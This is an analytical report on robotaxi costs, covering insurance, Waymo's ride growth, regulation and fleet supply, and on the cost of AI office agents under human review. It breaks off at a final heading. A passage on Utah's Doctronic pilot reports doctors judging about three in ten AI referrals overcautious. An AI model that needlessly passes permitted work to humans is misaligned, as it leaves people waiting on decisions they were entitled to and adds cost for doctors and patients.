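Pony.ai has published the clearest insurance figures for a driverless fleet. *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, its third-quarter filing, reports that the renewed premium for each seventh-generation car is 19 percent lower than the previous one. That cut lowered the premium from about 50 percent of a human-driven taxi's in 2025 to about 40 percent now.

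The filing gives no amounts in yuan. If insuring a human-driven taxi costs 20,000 yuan a year, an invented figure, Pony.ai's premium fell from 10,000 to 8,000. At 23 rides a day:

| | Premium per year | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|
| Human-driven taxi | 20,000 yuan | 2.38 yuan |
| Pony.ai, 2025 | 10,000 yuan | 1.19 yuan |
| Pony.ai, after renewal | 8,000 yuan | 0.95 yuan |

The cheaper renewal premium saves 0.24 yuan a ride, a little under 2 percent of the 13-yuan average fare in Guangzhou. The saving over a human-driven taxi is larger, at 1.43 yuan or 11 percent of the fare, though a taxi shared by two drivers might make more trips a day, which would narrow the gap. The number of rides a day affects the insurance cost per ride more than the discount does. At 15 rides a day, the cheaper premium costs 1.46 yuan a ride, more than the old premium cost at 23 rides a day.

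Pony.ai credits its safety record, which is probably part of the explanation. But insurers also had another year of claims to study, and that alone could reduce U without any change in how the cars drive.

The number of crashes is also hard to infer from the premium. Suppose 70 yuan of every 100 in a taxi's premium pays claims and the other 30 covers the insurer's costs and margin. If the premium drops to 40 yuan while costs and margin stay at 30, claims have fallen by 86 percent, from 70 yuan to 10. If costs and margin shrink in proportion to the premium, claims have fallen by only 60 percent, to 28 yuan. Either would be a good result, but an operator deciding how much to spend on safety would want to know which is right.

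### Cover for a robotaxi in private hands

Tesla plans to sell Cybercabs to the public and is leaving insurance to the buyers. *Roamly Targets Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Cybercab Owners* (Scott, 2026) describes the coverage gap this creates for a car that no human ever drives, and a policy the insurer Roamly has designed to fill it. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), standard liability policies were not written for self-driving cars, and insurers have begun to price robotaxis by the mile.

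Per-mile insurance suits an owner who sends the car out only on some days. It also makes insurance a variable cost instead of a fixed one, so the owner pays for empty miles too. At a hypothetical rate of 10 cents a mile, insurance for a five-mile ride costs 50 cents if the car drives only those five miles. It costs 96 cents if the car drives 1.92 miles per paid mile, the ratio Hubbard found for Waymo in California.

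A human driver can earn a lower premium by driving carefully, but a Cybercab's private owner can only keep the car clean and in good repair, because Tesla decides how it drives. If Tesla releases a bad update, the owner's premium may go up at the next renewal. Tesla would bear a cost only if insurers recovered money from it or higher premiums put buyers off.

### Does insurance reward safety?

For common crashes, insurance rewards safety. Pony.ai's premium fell, which the company attributed to its safety record. Insurers also have leverage over operators, because a company can't get a permit in California without showing it is able to pay claims. A large insurer sees claims from many fleets and could notice that one operator's cars hit more cyclists than another's, if the operators share their data.

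The case is much weaker for rare disasters. If a software release doubled the rate of serious crashes, a fleet like Waymo's would have about six in 271 million miles, roughly a year's driving, instead of about three. But a fleet whose risk had not changed would by chance have six or more about one time in twelve. An insurer could therefore wait a year and still not know whether anything was wrong, and by then the operator would have released many more versions. The legal minimum also covers only the first $5 million. The operator bears any loss above that unless it buys more cover, and an accident big enough to bankrupt it would leave some of the bill unpaid.

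The savings would also be small. With the invented claim costs used earlier, halving Waymo's remaining claims would save about two cents a ride, or roughly $600,000 a year, enough for only a few engineers. An operator has much stronger reasons than its premium to be careful. An insurer probably had little to pay for the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026, but Waymo still lost its freeway service in California because of them.

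## Is cost what holds robotaxis back?

Cost per ride probably did not slow Waymo in 2026. The company kept adding cars and cities while a growing share of its driving earned nothing. The timing of the slowdown fits Waymo's pauses after driving mistakes better than it fits cost, and laws and permits largely decide which cities have a service. Cost matters more in China, where the cars are cheap but a ride sells for about two dollars.

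### Waymo's rides since 2023

Waymo sold about 10,000 rides a week in early 2023 and 200,000 two years later, according to a TechCrunch report that Human Progress quotes. The figures from April 2025 onwards come from FutureSearch's late November 2026 forecast of Waymo's ride count.

| Date | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 10,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| Early 2025 | 200,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
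| Early February 2026 | 400,000 |
| Late March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "over half a million" |

Waymo's rides grew by about 13 percent a month in the first two years and by about 6 percent a month in the third. They then rose by a quarter in seven weeks, and Waymo has announced no new milestone in the eight months since.

Waymo said in *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, repeated the target in February, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Waymo was providing 500,000 rides a week in late March, so it needed to grow by 8 percent a month for nine months to reach the target. At the previous year's pace, it would have reached about 800,000, so it would probably have missed the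 target even without setbacks.

"Over half a million" rides could mean 510,000 or 700,000. In an older forecast page, FutureSearch says Alphabet repeated the 500,000 figure in July and treats that as a flat quarter, but Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, mentioned only Waymo's new vehicle and gave no ride count. The official figure is unchanged because Alphabet hasn't updated it, so it is weak evidence about whether ridership has grown.

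### Why the other measures disagree

Other measures of Waymo's size kept rising between spring and autumn, at very different rates:

| Measure | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles a week | 3.9 million | 6 million | +54% |
| Cars | 3,871 | 4,488 | +16% |
| Cities | 11 | 15 | +36% |
| California rides a week | 330,400 | 357,000 | +8% |

The California row obscures a slump. Waymo's daily rides there fell from 47,205 in April to 44,964 in June, and Hubbard calculates that July and August were about 9 percent below June. Daily rides then rose 24 percent in September to a record.

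Miles can grow much faster than rides. Between the second and third quarters, Waymo's California miles rose 18 percent while its rides fell 3 percent, because more of the driving was empty and the average ride lengthened from 3.93 to 4.25 miles. Rides per mile therefore fell 18 percent. If they fell as much across the country, 54 percent more miles would mean about 26 percent more rides, an increase from 500,000 a week to 630,000.

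California's rides suggest a lower total. In April they made up about two thirds of the national total of 500,000. If that proportion held, California's 357,000 rides in September imply about 540,000 nationally. Both estimates are rough, but they fall in or near FutureSearch's range of 550,000 to 700,000, so rides have probably grown by between a tenth and a third since March.

The number of cities Waymo serves overstates its growth because it starts with few cars in each one. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, against about 100 in Dallas and a little over 50 each in Houston and Orlando. The roughly 2,100 cars in California each gave about 24 rides a day in September. If the national total was between 500,000 and 540,000 rides a week, the 1,600 cars elsewhere each gave only 13 to 16 a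 day.

### Tesla, the Chinese fleets and the share of the market

Tesla's cars had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by 22 July, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). They reached a million in early September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). In October, Elon Musk said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest" after Tesla's cars covered 438,000 miles in Austin in a week, against 406,000 for Waymo. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) points out that the Waymo figure was an average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months late. Tesla's best week across all its cities came to 558,000 miles, a seventh of Waymo's weekly average across all its cities that spring.

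On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether these include miles with a human supervisor. If they do not, Tesla's cars must have averaged at least 840,000 miles a week since mid-October, which is possible at their recent rate of growth. The size of the fleet is also uncertain. A crowd-sourced tracker counts more than 1,300 vehicles, but according to Molla, early in 2026 most of the roughly 500 cars that Tesla called robotaxis had human drivers.

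In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 vehicles at the end of September. Baidu's Apollo Go gives about 250,000 rides a week, half as many as Waymo, in 22 cities worldwide. If each car gives 15 to 23 rides a day, the range Pony.ai has reported, Apollo Go would need between 1,600 and 2,400 cars.

Even where robotaxis are most common, human drivers still provide most paid rides. Uber and Lyft together make 25 to 27 million trips a month in California, according to Donnelly's blog post *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California*, which cites the state regulator. Waymo's 1.53 million rides in September were 5 to 6 percent of the three companies' total. Its share must be higher in San Francisco and Los Angeles, because the statewide total includes places it does not serve. If half of Uber and Lyft's trips were within Waymo's territory, its share there would be about 10 percent. Passenger travel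 in California's driverless taxis was under half a million miles a month until mid-2024 but reached nearly five million by September 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*.

### Is each ride too expensive?

In 2026 Waymo kept buying cars when it could not fill the ones it had and expanded beyond dense cities with high fares, which an operator short of money would not do. Waymo's California miles with no ride assigned rose by 50 percent in a single quarter. Those miles use staff time as well as electricity, because the cars stopped for remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, however many riders they carried. Waymo still opened four more cities between April and October.

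Waymo could do this because investors had given it $16 billion in February. Mawakana says the company is trying to become more cost-effective, but it doesn't need each ride to pay for the next one. A company that had to fund its growth from fares would have behaved differently, so cost may start to hold Waymo back once its investors want their money back.

Pony.ai, which operates in China, pays perhaps a quarter to a third as much for a car as Waymo does for a Jaguar, yet its fleet has not overtaken Waymo's. This suggests that the price of the car is not the main obstacle. Pony.ai also collects about a tenth as much per ride, and these low fares seem to cancel most of the advantage of a cheap car.

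Pony.ai's choice of where to expand next also suggests that fares matter. 每日经济新闻 reports that Uber and other partners have committed to deploying more than 4,000 of its robotaxis, including over 2,000 in five European cities such as London and Manchester. The partners will pay much of the cost of the cars, so Pony.ai can grow without waiting for Chinese fares to cover its research spending. There is some evidence that profit per car also helps growth in China. Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue rose 165 percent in the year after its Guangzhou cars first broke even, though part of the increase came from delivering cars to partners.

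### Are there enough cars?

FutureSearch estimates that a million rides a week would take about 7,200 cars, each making 20 trips a day. Waymo needed 3,600 cars for 500,000 rides a week and had been adding 265 to 300 a month. At that rate, adding another 3,600 would have taken at least a year, so the number of cars alone put the December target out of reach unless deliveries sped up or each car made more trips.

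Yet a shortage of cars can't explain why rides fell over the summer. A shortage should have made each car busier, but more of their driving was empty. In August observers counted roughly 950 Ojais parked at Waymo's plant in Arizona, while the fleet grew by only about 120 cars a month between the June and November recall notices. Some of the parked cars may still have needed equipment, but Waymo had more vehicles than it was putting on the road.

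Tariffs and import rules are more of a threat to future supply than a cause of the slowdown. The US Commerce Department restricts Chinese technology in connected cars, but Waymo can still import the Ojai because it adds the electronics in Arizona. Thousands have entered through the Port of Los Angeles.

At a hearing in February, Senator Bernie Moreno told Waymo's safety chief that the company seemed to be "getting in bed with China". He and Senator Elissa Slotkin then introduced a bill to ban imports of vehicles with Chinese links. FutureSearch has raised its probability of a federal restriction from 15 percent in May to 33 percent, because someone is more likely to close such a visible workaround. The Hyundai that might replace the Ojai would not be ready immediately, since FutureSearch expects its first paid ride around May 2027.

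### Who is allowed to drive where?

In the United States, the federal government regulates how a car is built, and states mostly decide whether it may carry passengers without a driver, so the rules vary by state. Arizona, for example, does not require a company to get permission before it charges fares, while California requires approval from two agencies.

The Ojai is almost a controlled test of that difference's effect. Waymo began charging for rides in the new vehicle in Phoenix on 29 July 2026. In California, the utilities commission had suspended Waymo's request to use it, and approved the request only on 14 August. Five days later, Washenko (2026), in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, reported that anyone in San Francisco, Los Angeles or Phoenix could ride in one. The company and the vehicle were the same in both states, and the delay in California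 can't have come from the price of a ride.

The August decision also allowed Waymo to expand across 18 counties, including Sacramento and San Diego. The area it reports on to the state more than tripled, from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298, but the service itself has spread less. Waymo said the expansion would be gradual, and although it had the permission it needed to operate in Sacramento, the city was not among the 15 it served in October.

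Elsewhere the law keeps Waymo from running a driverless service. New York City lets it test with a person behind the wheel but has no rules for a driverless service. In London, Waymo needs several approvals, including a permit from Transport for London, and the British government opened applications for its pilot scheme only in May 2026. Waymo is testing about 100 cars there with a specialist on board. Expensive taxis make London an attractive market, so cost is an unlikely reason for the wait. Kothari writes that the vast majority of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, which place fewer restrictions on driverless cars.

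Federal rules matter most for vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals, because the government wrote its safety standards for cars that people drive. A rule change in July 2026 cleared the way for Tesla's Cybercab, according to *Tesla's Cybercab car park lap isn't the real story* (Popa, 2026). The Cybercab was carrying paying riders in Austin by September, so the law had been a real barrier for that vehicle.

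Congress has done much less. A House subcommittee passed a bill on driverless cars 12 to 11 in February, but the bill has not moved since. A similar bill passed the House unanimously but died in the Senate in 2018, opposed by unions, disability groups, trial lawyers and state regulators. FutureSearch gives new legislation a 2 percent chance of becoming law before January 2027. Companies will have to keep negotiating state by state.

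### Did caution cause the slump?

If caution is what limits robotaxis, growth should stop after driving mistakes and resume once the company trusts its software again, even where no regulator has intervened. That is roughly what happened in California. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May, rides fell, and they recovered in September after freeway service resumed. Tolomia (2026) reported that the company also stopped service in Atlanta that month while it worked on detecting flooded roads, and in Dallas and Houston ahead of storms. Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that when the California regulator barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November, the company paused freeway rides in every market.

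Caution explains the fall in rides better than it explains the slower growth that came before. Hubbard's earlier analysis of the state data found that growth in California was already slowing in the first quarter, before the freeway pause. The state had also approved the Ojai and a larger service area before September's rebound, so the reopened freeways can't explain all of it.

Caution is partly a matter of cost, but that cost is separate from the cost of a ride. Waymo could keep its cars on freeways and accept more mistakes, or spend more on testing before each release to reduce them. A cheaper car would help with neither, because engineers would still have to find the fault and the company would still have to persuade a regulator that the fix worked.

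### Do enough people want rides?

The rise in empty miles is the best evidence for weak demand. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than ridership, but he also lists preparation for new areas and an uneven recovery from the freeway pause as possible causes. Waymo provides fewer than one in ten rides statewide and there is no public record of its fares over the period, so outsiders cannot easily tell these explanations apart.

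However, riders returned quickly when the service improved. September's 24 percent jump would be surprising if most people who wanted a driverless ride already had one. Demand was also strong earlier, when Fortune (2024) reported more than 150,000 people on the waiting list in Los Angeles. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes an analysis by the data company Gridwise that found drivers there working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. Other causes could have contributed, but one would expect this result if Waymo were taking riders from them.

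Demand also depends on price and on what the service offers. A robotaxi that avoids freeways is a poor way to cross Los Angeles, so when a company pauses freeway service for safety, the drop in rides can look like weak demand. Lower fares would fill some of the empty cars, but a company whose cost per ride already exceeds the fare has less room to cut prices.

### Promises and what came of them

In 2019, Musk promised a million robotaxis by 2020. In December 2026 Tesla has about 1,300, even by a generous count. The pay package that shareholders approved for him in November 2025 includes a target of a million robotaxis in operation.

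Waymo has also made announcements too early. It declared that its fully self-driving cars had arrived, but a year and a half later, in May 2019, a woman in a Phoenix suburb who had used the service since the previous August told Fortune (2019) that someone had always been in the driver's seat.

The record for 2026 is better. In February, Mawakana named six cities where Waymo expected to start commercial service that year: Nashville, Washington, Detroit, Las Vegas, San Diego and Denver. All but Washington and Detroit were open by October. Waymo also said in February that it was laying the groundwork for more than 20 additional cities, which was not a firm commitment to open them. It has opened nine since then.

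Outside forecasters have erred in both directions. In May, FutureSearch put the most likely date for the first paid Ojai ride at 1 October, but the ride took place two months earlier. Its forecast for the first paid driverless ride in London has slipped from August 2027 to February 2028. Morgan Stanley expected Tesla to have about 1,000 robotaxis by the end of 2026. Tesla has apparently passed that number, if the count covers cars that drive without supervision. These are too few cases to prove much, but forecasts held up best when they concerned the next step in a place where the company already had permission, and did much worse when they required a new legal regime or a thousandfold increase in scale.

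### Is the stall ending?

There is a good case that Waymo, which grew twentyfold in two years, simply had a bad summer, and that its plateau mostly reflects a gap between company announcements. Its weekly miles are up by half since spring, and California had its busiest month on record in September. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October the company announced new territory in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area, to open within a week. The added area is about the size of Tesla's whole service area in Houston. The new vehicle has its California approval, and FutureSearch expects Hyundais to start joining the fleet in December.

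The November events weaken that case but do not overturn it. Waymo's freeway service stopped again, and storms halted its Bay Area service for two days. The next likely test is Alphabet's earnings call in late January or early February 2027. FutureSearch expects Waymo or its parent to report about 650,000 weekly rides by then, with a 10 percent chance of 510,000 or fewer and a 10 percent chance of 880,000 or more. Reaching 650,000 would mean 62 percent growth in a year, after rides doubled the year before.

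## Do AI agents doing office work face the same costs?

Office agents have the same kinds of cost as robotaxis, but in very different proportions. They don't need a vehicle, and the software can be cheap to run, so most of the cost comes from paying people to check the work and from the mistakes they miss. An agent that fails more than half the time can be cheaper than a person if a missed mistake costs a few hundred dollars, but one that succeeds four times out of five can still be more expensive if a missed mistake costs several thousand.

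### The cost of an accepted task

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by opening files, writing code and running it. The equivalent of a paid ride is an accepted task, meaning one that a reviewer lets through. Its cost is

(r + h) ÷ s + e × L,

where r is the cost of running the agent for one attempt, h is the cost of a person's time to review it, and s is the share of attempts the reviewer accepts. The last term covers mistakes: e is the share of accepted tasks with an error the reviewer missed, and L is the average loss from such an error.

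Suppose a person would do a task for $100. Each attempt by an AI agent costs $3 to run and $25 to review, the reviewer accepts 46 percent of attempts, and 2 percent of accepted tasks hide an error that costs $500. An accepted result takes 2.2 attempts on average, which cost about $61. Missed errors add $10, for a total of about $71. If each missed error cost $5,000 instead, the total would be about $161.

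The dollar amounts and the 2 percent are invented, but the 46 percent is OpenAI's estimate of how often its agents finish research tasks of two to four hours unaided. OpenAI's highest and lowest published estimates for particular kinds of work, 79 and 25 percent, give very different results with the same prices:

| Share of attempts accepted | Cost if an error loses $500 | Cost if an error loses $5,000 |
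|---|---|---|
| 25% | $122 | $212 |
| 46% | $71 | $161 |
| 79% | $45 | $135 |

Of the $71 cost per accepted task, review accounts for $54 and running the agent for less than $7. Halving the price of the AI would save about $3, while halving the review time would save $27 if the reviewer still caught as many errors. If the faster review doubled the missed errors to 4 percent, the total cost would still fall from $71 to $54 when each missed error costs $500, but it would rise from $161 to $234 when each costs $5,000.

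The $100 leaves out the cost of the person's own mistakes. If the person's work also contained an unnoticed $5,000 error 2 percent of the time, it would cost $200 on average, and the agent would be cheaper. At 1 percent it would cost $150, and the person would be slightly cheaper. A company therefore needs to know its own staff's error rate before it can tell whether the agent saves money, and that rate is usually harder to find than the AI bill.

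### A second attempt often fails like the first

Dividing by s assumes that retries are independent, meaning an agent that has just failed a task has the same chance of success on the next attempt. Evidence on current models suggests this is too optimistic.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions, putting each question to each model six times. The questions, which come in 136 families of four close variants, are easy for people, such as counting the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, so the scores understate how well models do on ordinary simple tasks.

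The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8 percent of questions correctly on a single try. With four tries, the share it answered correctly at least once rose only to 97.9 percent, because it kept missing the same questions. If the tries had been independent, four would have almost guaranteed at least one correct answer to any question. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

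If office work follows this pattern, blind retries would waste money. In the extreme case, the agent always succeeds on 46 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest, so it makes sense to try each task once and give the failures to a person. In the example, the company would pay $28 for each attempt, $100 for each of the 54 percent of tasks that fail, and an average of about $5 a task for errors in the others. The total is $87 a task, which is still cheaper than using a person but saves less than half as much as the formula predicted.

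An accepted attempt saves $90, the $100 fee minus $10 of expected errors, so a $28 attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above 28 ÷ 90, or 31 percent. This threshold does not depend on whether attempts are independent, and it also applies to each retry. A reviewer's comments may raise the chance of success on a second attempt, but the benchmark did not test this because it repeated each question without feedback.

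Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that two common ways of controlling errors have limits. One way is to have another model check the work. Different models often failed the same question, so a second model would catch fewer errors than it would if its mistakes were unrelated. In one family of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. The other way is to keep the agent to work it does well, as robotaxi operators do with an operating domain. That works for broad categories, such as image work, which a company could keep away from the agent because most wrong answers came from reading images. It works less well for individual tasks, because a model that failed one question usually got its close variants right. Each of the 12 best models failed only one of the four variants in 61 to 85 percent of the families where it failed any.

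### Long tasks multiply small errors

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and every step has to be right, the chance of finishing a task of n steps is pⁿ:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If one uncorrected mistake ruins the task, an agent that gets 99 percent of steps right will fail most 100-step tasks. But an agent can often notice a mistake and undo it, for example when its code won't run, whereas a self-driving car can't undo a collision. If the agent corrects nine mistakes out of ten, its effective accuracy rises from 99 to 99.9 percent per step, and its success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 37 to 90 percent.

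Clustered errors make retries less useful, but they also leave more tasks free of failure than independent errors would. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered all four variants in a family correctly, four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 92.4 percent of families, compared with the 70 percent expected if each of the 16 answers had an independent 2.2 percent chance of being wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was right 95.6 percent of the time on one try, did so in 80.5 percent of families, compared with an expected 49 percent if its errors were independent.

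Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73 percent of wrong answers. These errors should be less of a problem in office work with text and code than in work with scanned forms and charts. People who tried the final set's original questions got about 9 percent wrong, mostly through slips, which is another reason not to assume in the comparison that humans make no mistakes.

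### What OpenAI's researchers get for their money

The most detailed public figures on agents at work come from OpenAI, which builds them. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish tasks from the company's own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs a finished model for users.

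At the invented prices above, an agent would have lost money on the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and made money on them in October. Better agents may not explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Learning which tasks to delegate raises the acceptance rate and so lowers costs, just as a better model does.

An agent that does most of a job and needs ten minutes of help may still be worth having, though under the formula the attempt would be a failure. OpenAI's September report, as The Rundown AI described it, found that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene. The same report left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts, which probably made the agents look more successful than they were.

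EconoTimes reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, valued at the prices outside customers pay, up 62 percent from September. At that rate, the median researcher would use $600,000 of AI over a year of 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, daily use was $23,000.

OpenAI did not publish a cost per task, but we can estimate a rough cost per hour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. Dividing the median daily spending of $2,400 per researcher by 46 gives about $52 an hour. The true average is probably higher, because a few researchers spend far more than the median.

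At $50 an hour, $3 buys less than four minutes of agent time. If the $100 task took the agent an hour, each accepted result would cost $173. But if a researcher's three-hour task costs $600 when a person does it, an agent that costs $50 to run and $50 to review would produce an accepted result for $227, with the other assumptions unchanged. Agents, like robotaxis, save the most where the people they replace are well paid, and OpenAI's researchers are an extreme case.

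The need for review limits how much agent work one person can oversee. Those 5.7 workdays are equivalent to almost six agents working a full day for each researcher, compared with 43 cars for each remote assistant at Waymo. A researcher who did nothing but check the agents' work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. Some of the work needs less than that. Anthropic has described its model Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken data pipeline, then asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix. A Waymo sends a similar request at a dark traffic signal, but the engineer has to understand the repair to answer well.

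OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" and of the agents' poor judgement about research. The company's mathematics releases show how much checking can remain after the writing is done. On 6 October it published a set of results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Yet the researchers still think the agents are worth having. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months, although the question was hypothetical.

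Rewriting old software is one of the more favourable jobs for an agent, because the new version's results can be checked against the old one's. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight such cases, from OpenAI and academic partners, in which agents updated and sped up ageing scientific programs. Much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results. The agents could not judge whether the science was right, and comparing results does not catch a scientific mistake that the new version copies from the old one.

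There is less evidence from companies that don't build AI. The consultancy Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and weak risk controls, but agents have improved a great deal since that forecast.

### People behind the software

Several well-known automated services have relied on human workers out of customers' sight. In Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, cameras and shelf sensors recorded what customers took, so they didn't have to stop at a till. The Information reported in April 2024 that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, against an internal target of 50. Amazon disputed the account and said staff checked only a small minority of visits.

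Whether the shop saves any labour depends on how many sales need review. If a review takes three minutes, checking 70 percent of sales takes an average of 2.1 minutes per sale, about as long as a cashier might need. Checking 5 percent takes an average of nine seconds. Amazon took the system out of its larger Fresh supermarkets in 2024. In January 2026 it announced that it would close all its Fresh and Go shops but keep selling the technology to other businesses. The system makes more sense in a stadium than in a supermarket, since a stadium has a few dozen products and long queues.

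Drive-through ordering had a similar problem. Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice ordering system, and disclosed in filings in late 2023 that workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70 percent of orders. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto had misled investors about how much human help the product needed. McDonald's ended its voice ordering trial with IBM in 2024, after testing in more than 100 restaurants. Taco Bell had voice ordering in over 500 restaurants by August 2025, when its chief digital officer told The Wall Street Journal that people might do better at busy sites. An order is worth only a few dollars, which leaves almost no money to pay a person to check it.

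Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats, the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that putting cost first had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff, up from 700. The company seems to have found that a minority of customers need a person, and that the cost of serving them doesn't cancel the savings on the rest.

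Two pilots in Utah have explicit rules for human checks, which are meant to shrink over time. Since October, software from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe from a short list of topical acne treatments. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

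If a doctor paid $150 an hour takes two minutes to check a prescription, each check costs $5. That would use up a patient's whole monthly fee, so the service could not survive at that price if a doctor always had to approve everything. But checking one prescription for each of the first 500 patients would cost only $2,500. Human support that ends after a fixed number of cases is a start-up cost, unlike Waymo's remote assistance, which is a cost of every ride.

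Reducing the checks does not reduce the cost of mistakes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Starting with acne creams keeps the likely loss per error small. The pilot is too new to show whether the checks will decrease on schedule, but the state's earlier pilot suggests they may not.

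That pilot lets software from Doctronic renew 191 common medicines. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for doctors to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. After seven months, doctors were still checking renewals in the first stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In April the state's medical licensing board had asked for the programme to be suspended immediately, but the state did not suspend it.

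In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed ones, at least one of the two doctors had approved 97 percent of all the recommended renewals. The AI sent the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and doctors judged about three in ten of these referrals overcautious. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, so the agreement rates are weak evidence of safety. The results are more useful for judging cost, because if the AI keeps referring 28 percent of requests, doctors will still handle more than a quarter of them after the routine checks end. Doctronic can tune the software to refer fewer, but then more difficult cases will go through without a doctor.

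### Call centres are shrinking slowly

On cost alone, customer service should be one of the first office jobs that AI replaces. The forum post *Where will call center workers go* puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a person and pennies with AI. But it also reports that some companies laid off their call-centre staff and soon rehired them, and that customers strongly prefer dealing with people.

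Having a person review each call would cost too much, because listening to a call takes as long as answering it, so nobody checks the AI's answer before the customer hears it. Suppose a call costs $6 when staff handle it and 20 cents when AI does, and the AI resolves 60 percent of calls and passes the rest to staff. The average cost falls to $2.60. But if 2 percent of the calls the AI keeps end with a wrong answer that costs the company $300, perhaps through a lost customer, the average rises by $3.60 to $6.20, slightly more than before. Staff will give some wrong answers too, but a small difference in error rates can outweigh a thirtyfold difference in price.

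Call center employment has begun to fall, though much more slowly than a thirtyfold price gap would suggest. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, put worldwide headcount at 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest. Before that, it had not fallen year over year in any quarter since at least 2009. Other office jobs in the same middle-income countries kept growing, so a general slowdown does not explain it. The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that does not prove they caused it, since companies have also been moving customers to websites and apps.

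Call-center companies expect larger savings. TP, one of the largest, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and cost cuts, and the chief executive of TaskUs has said that AI agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent.

By contrast, outsourcing was still growing in the Philippines, a centre of the trade, when Sellers (2026) reported on it in August in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that customer support would be "totally gone". The growth is compatible with Revelio Labs' figures, because the global decline began in high-income countries and AI can help move their work abroad as well as replace it. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade between countries when language is easier to trade too.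 The article also cites a 14 percent productivity gain for call-centre workers who use an AI assistant. Such gains can save jobs in a low-cost location, if they win it more business, and still reduce jobs worldwide.

### Why software spreads faster than robotaxis

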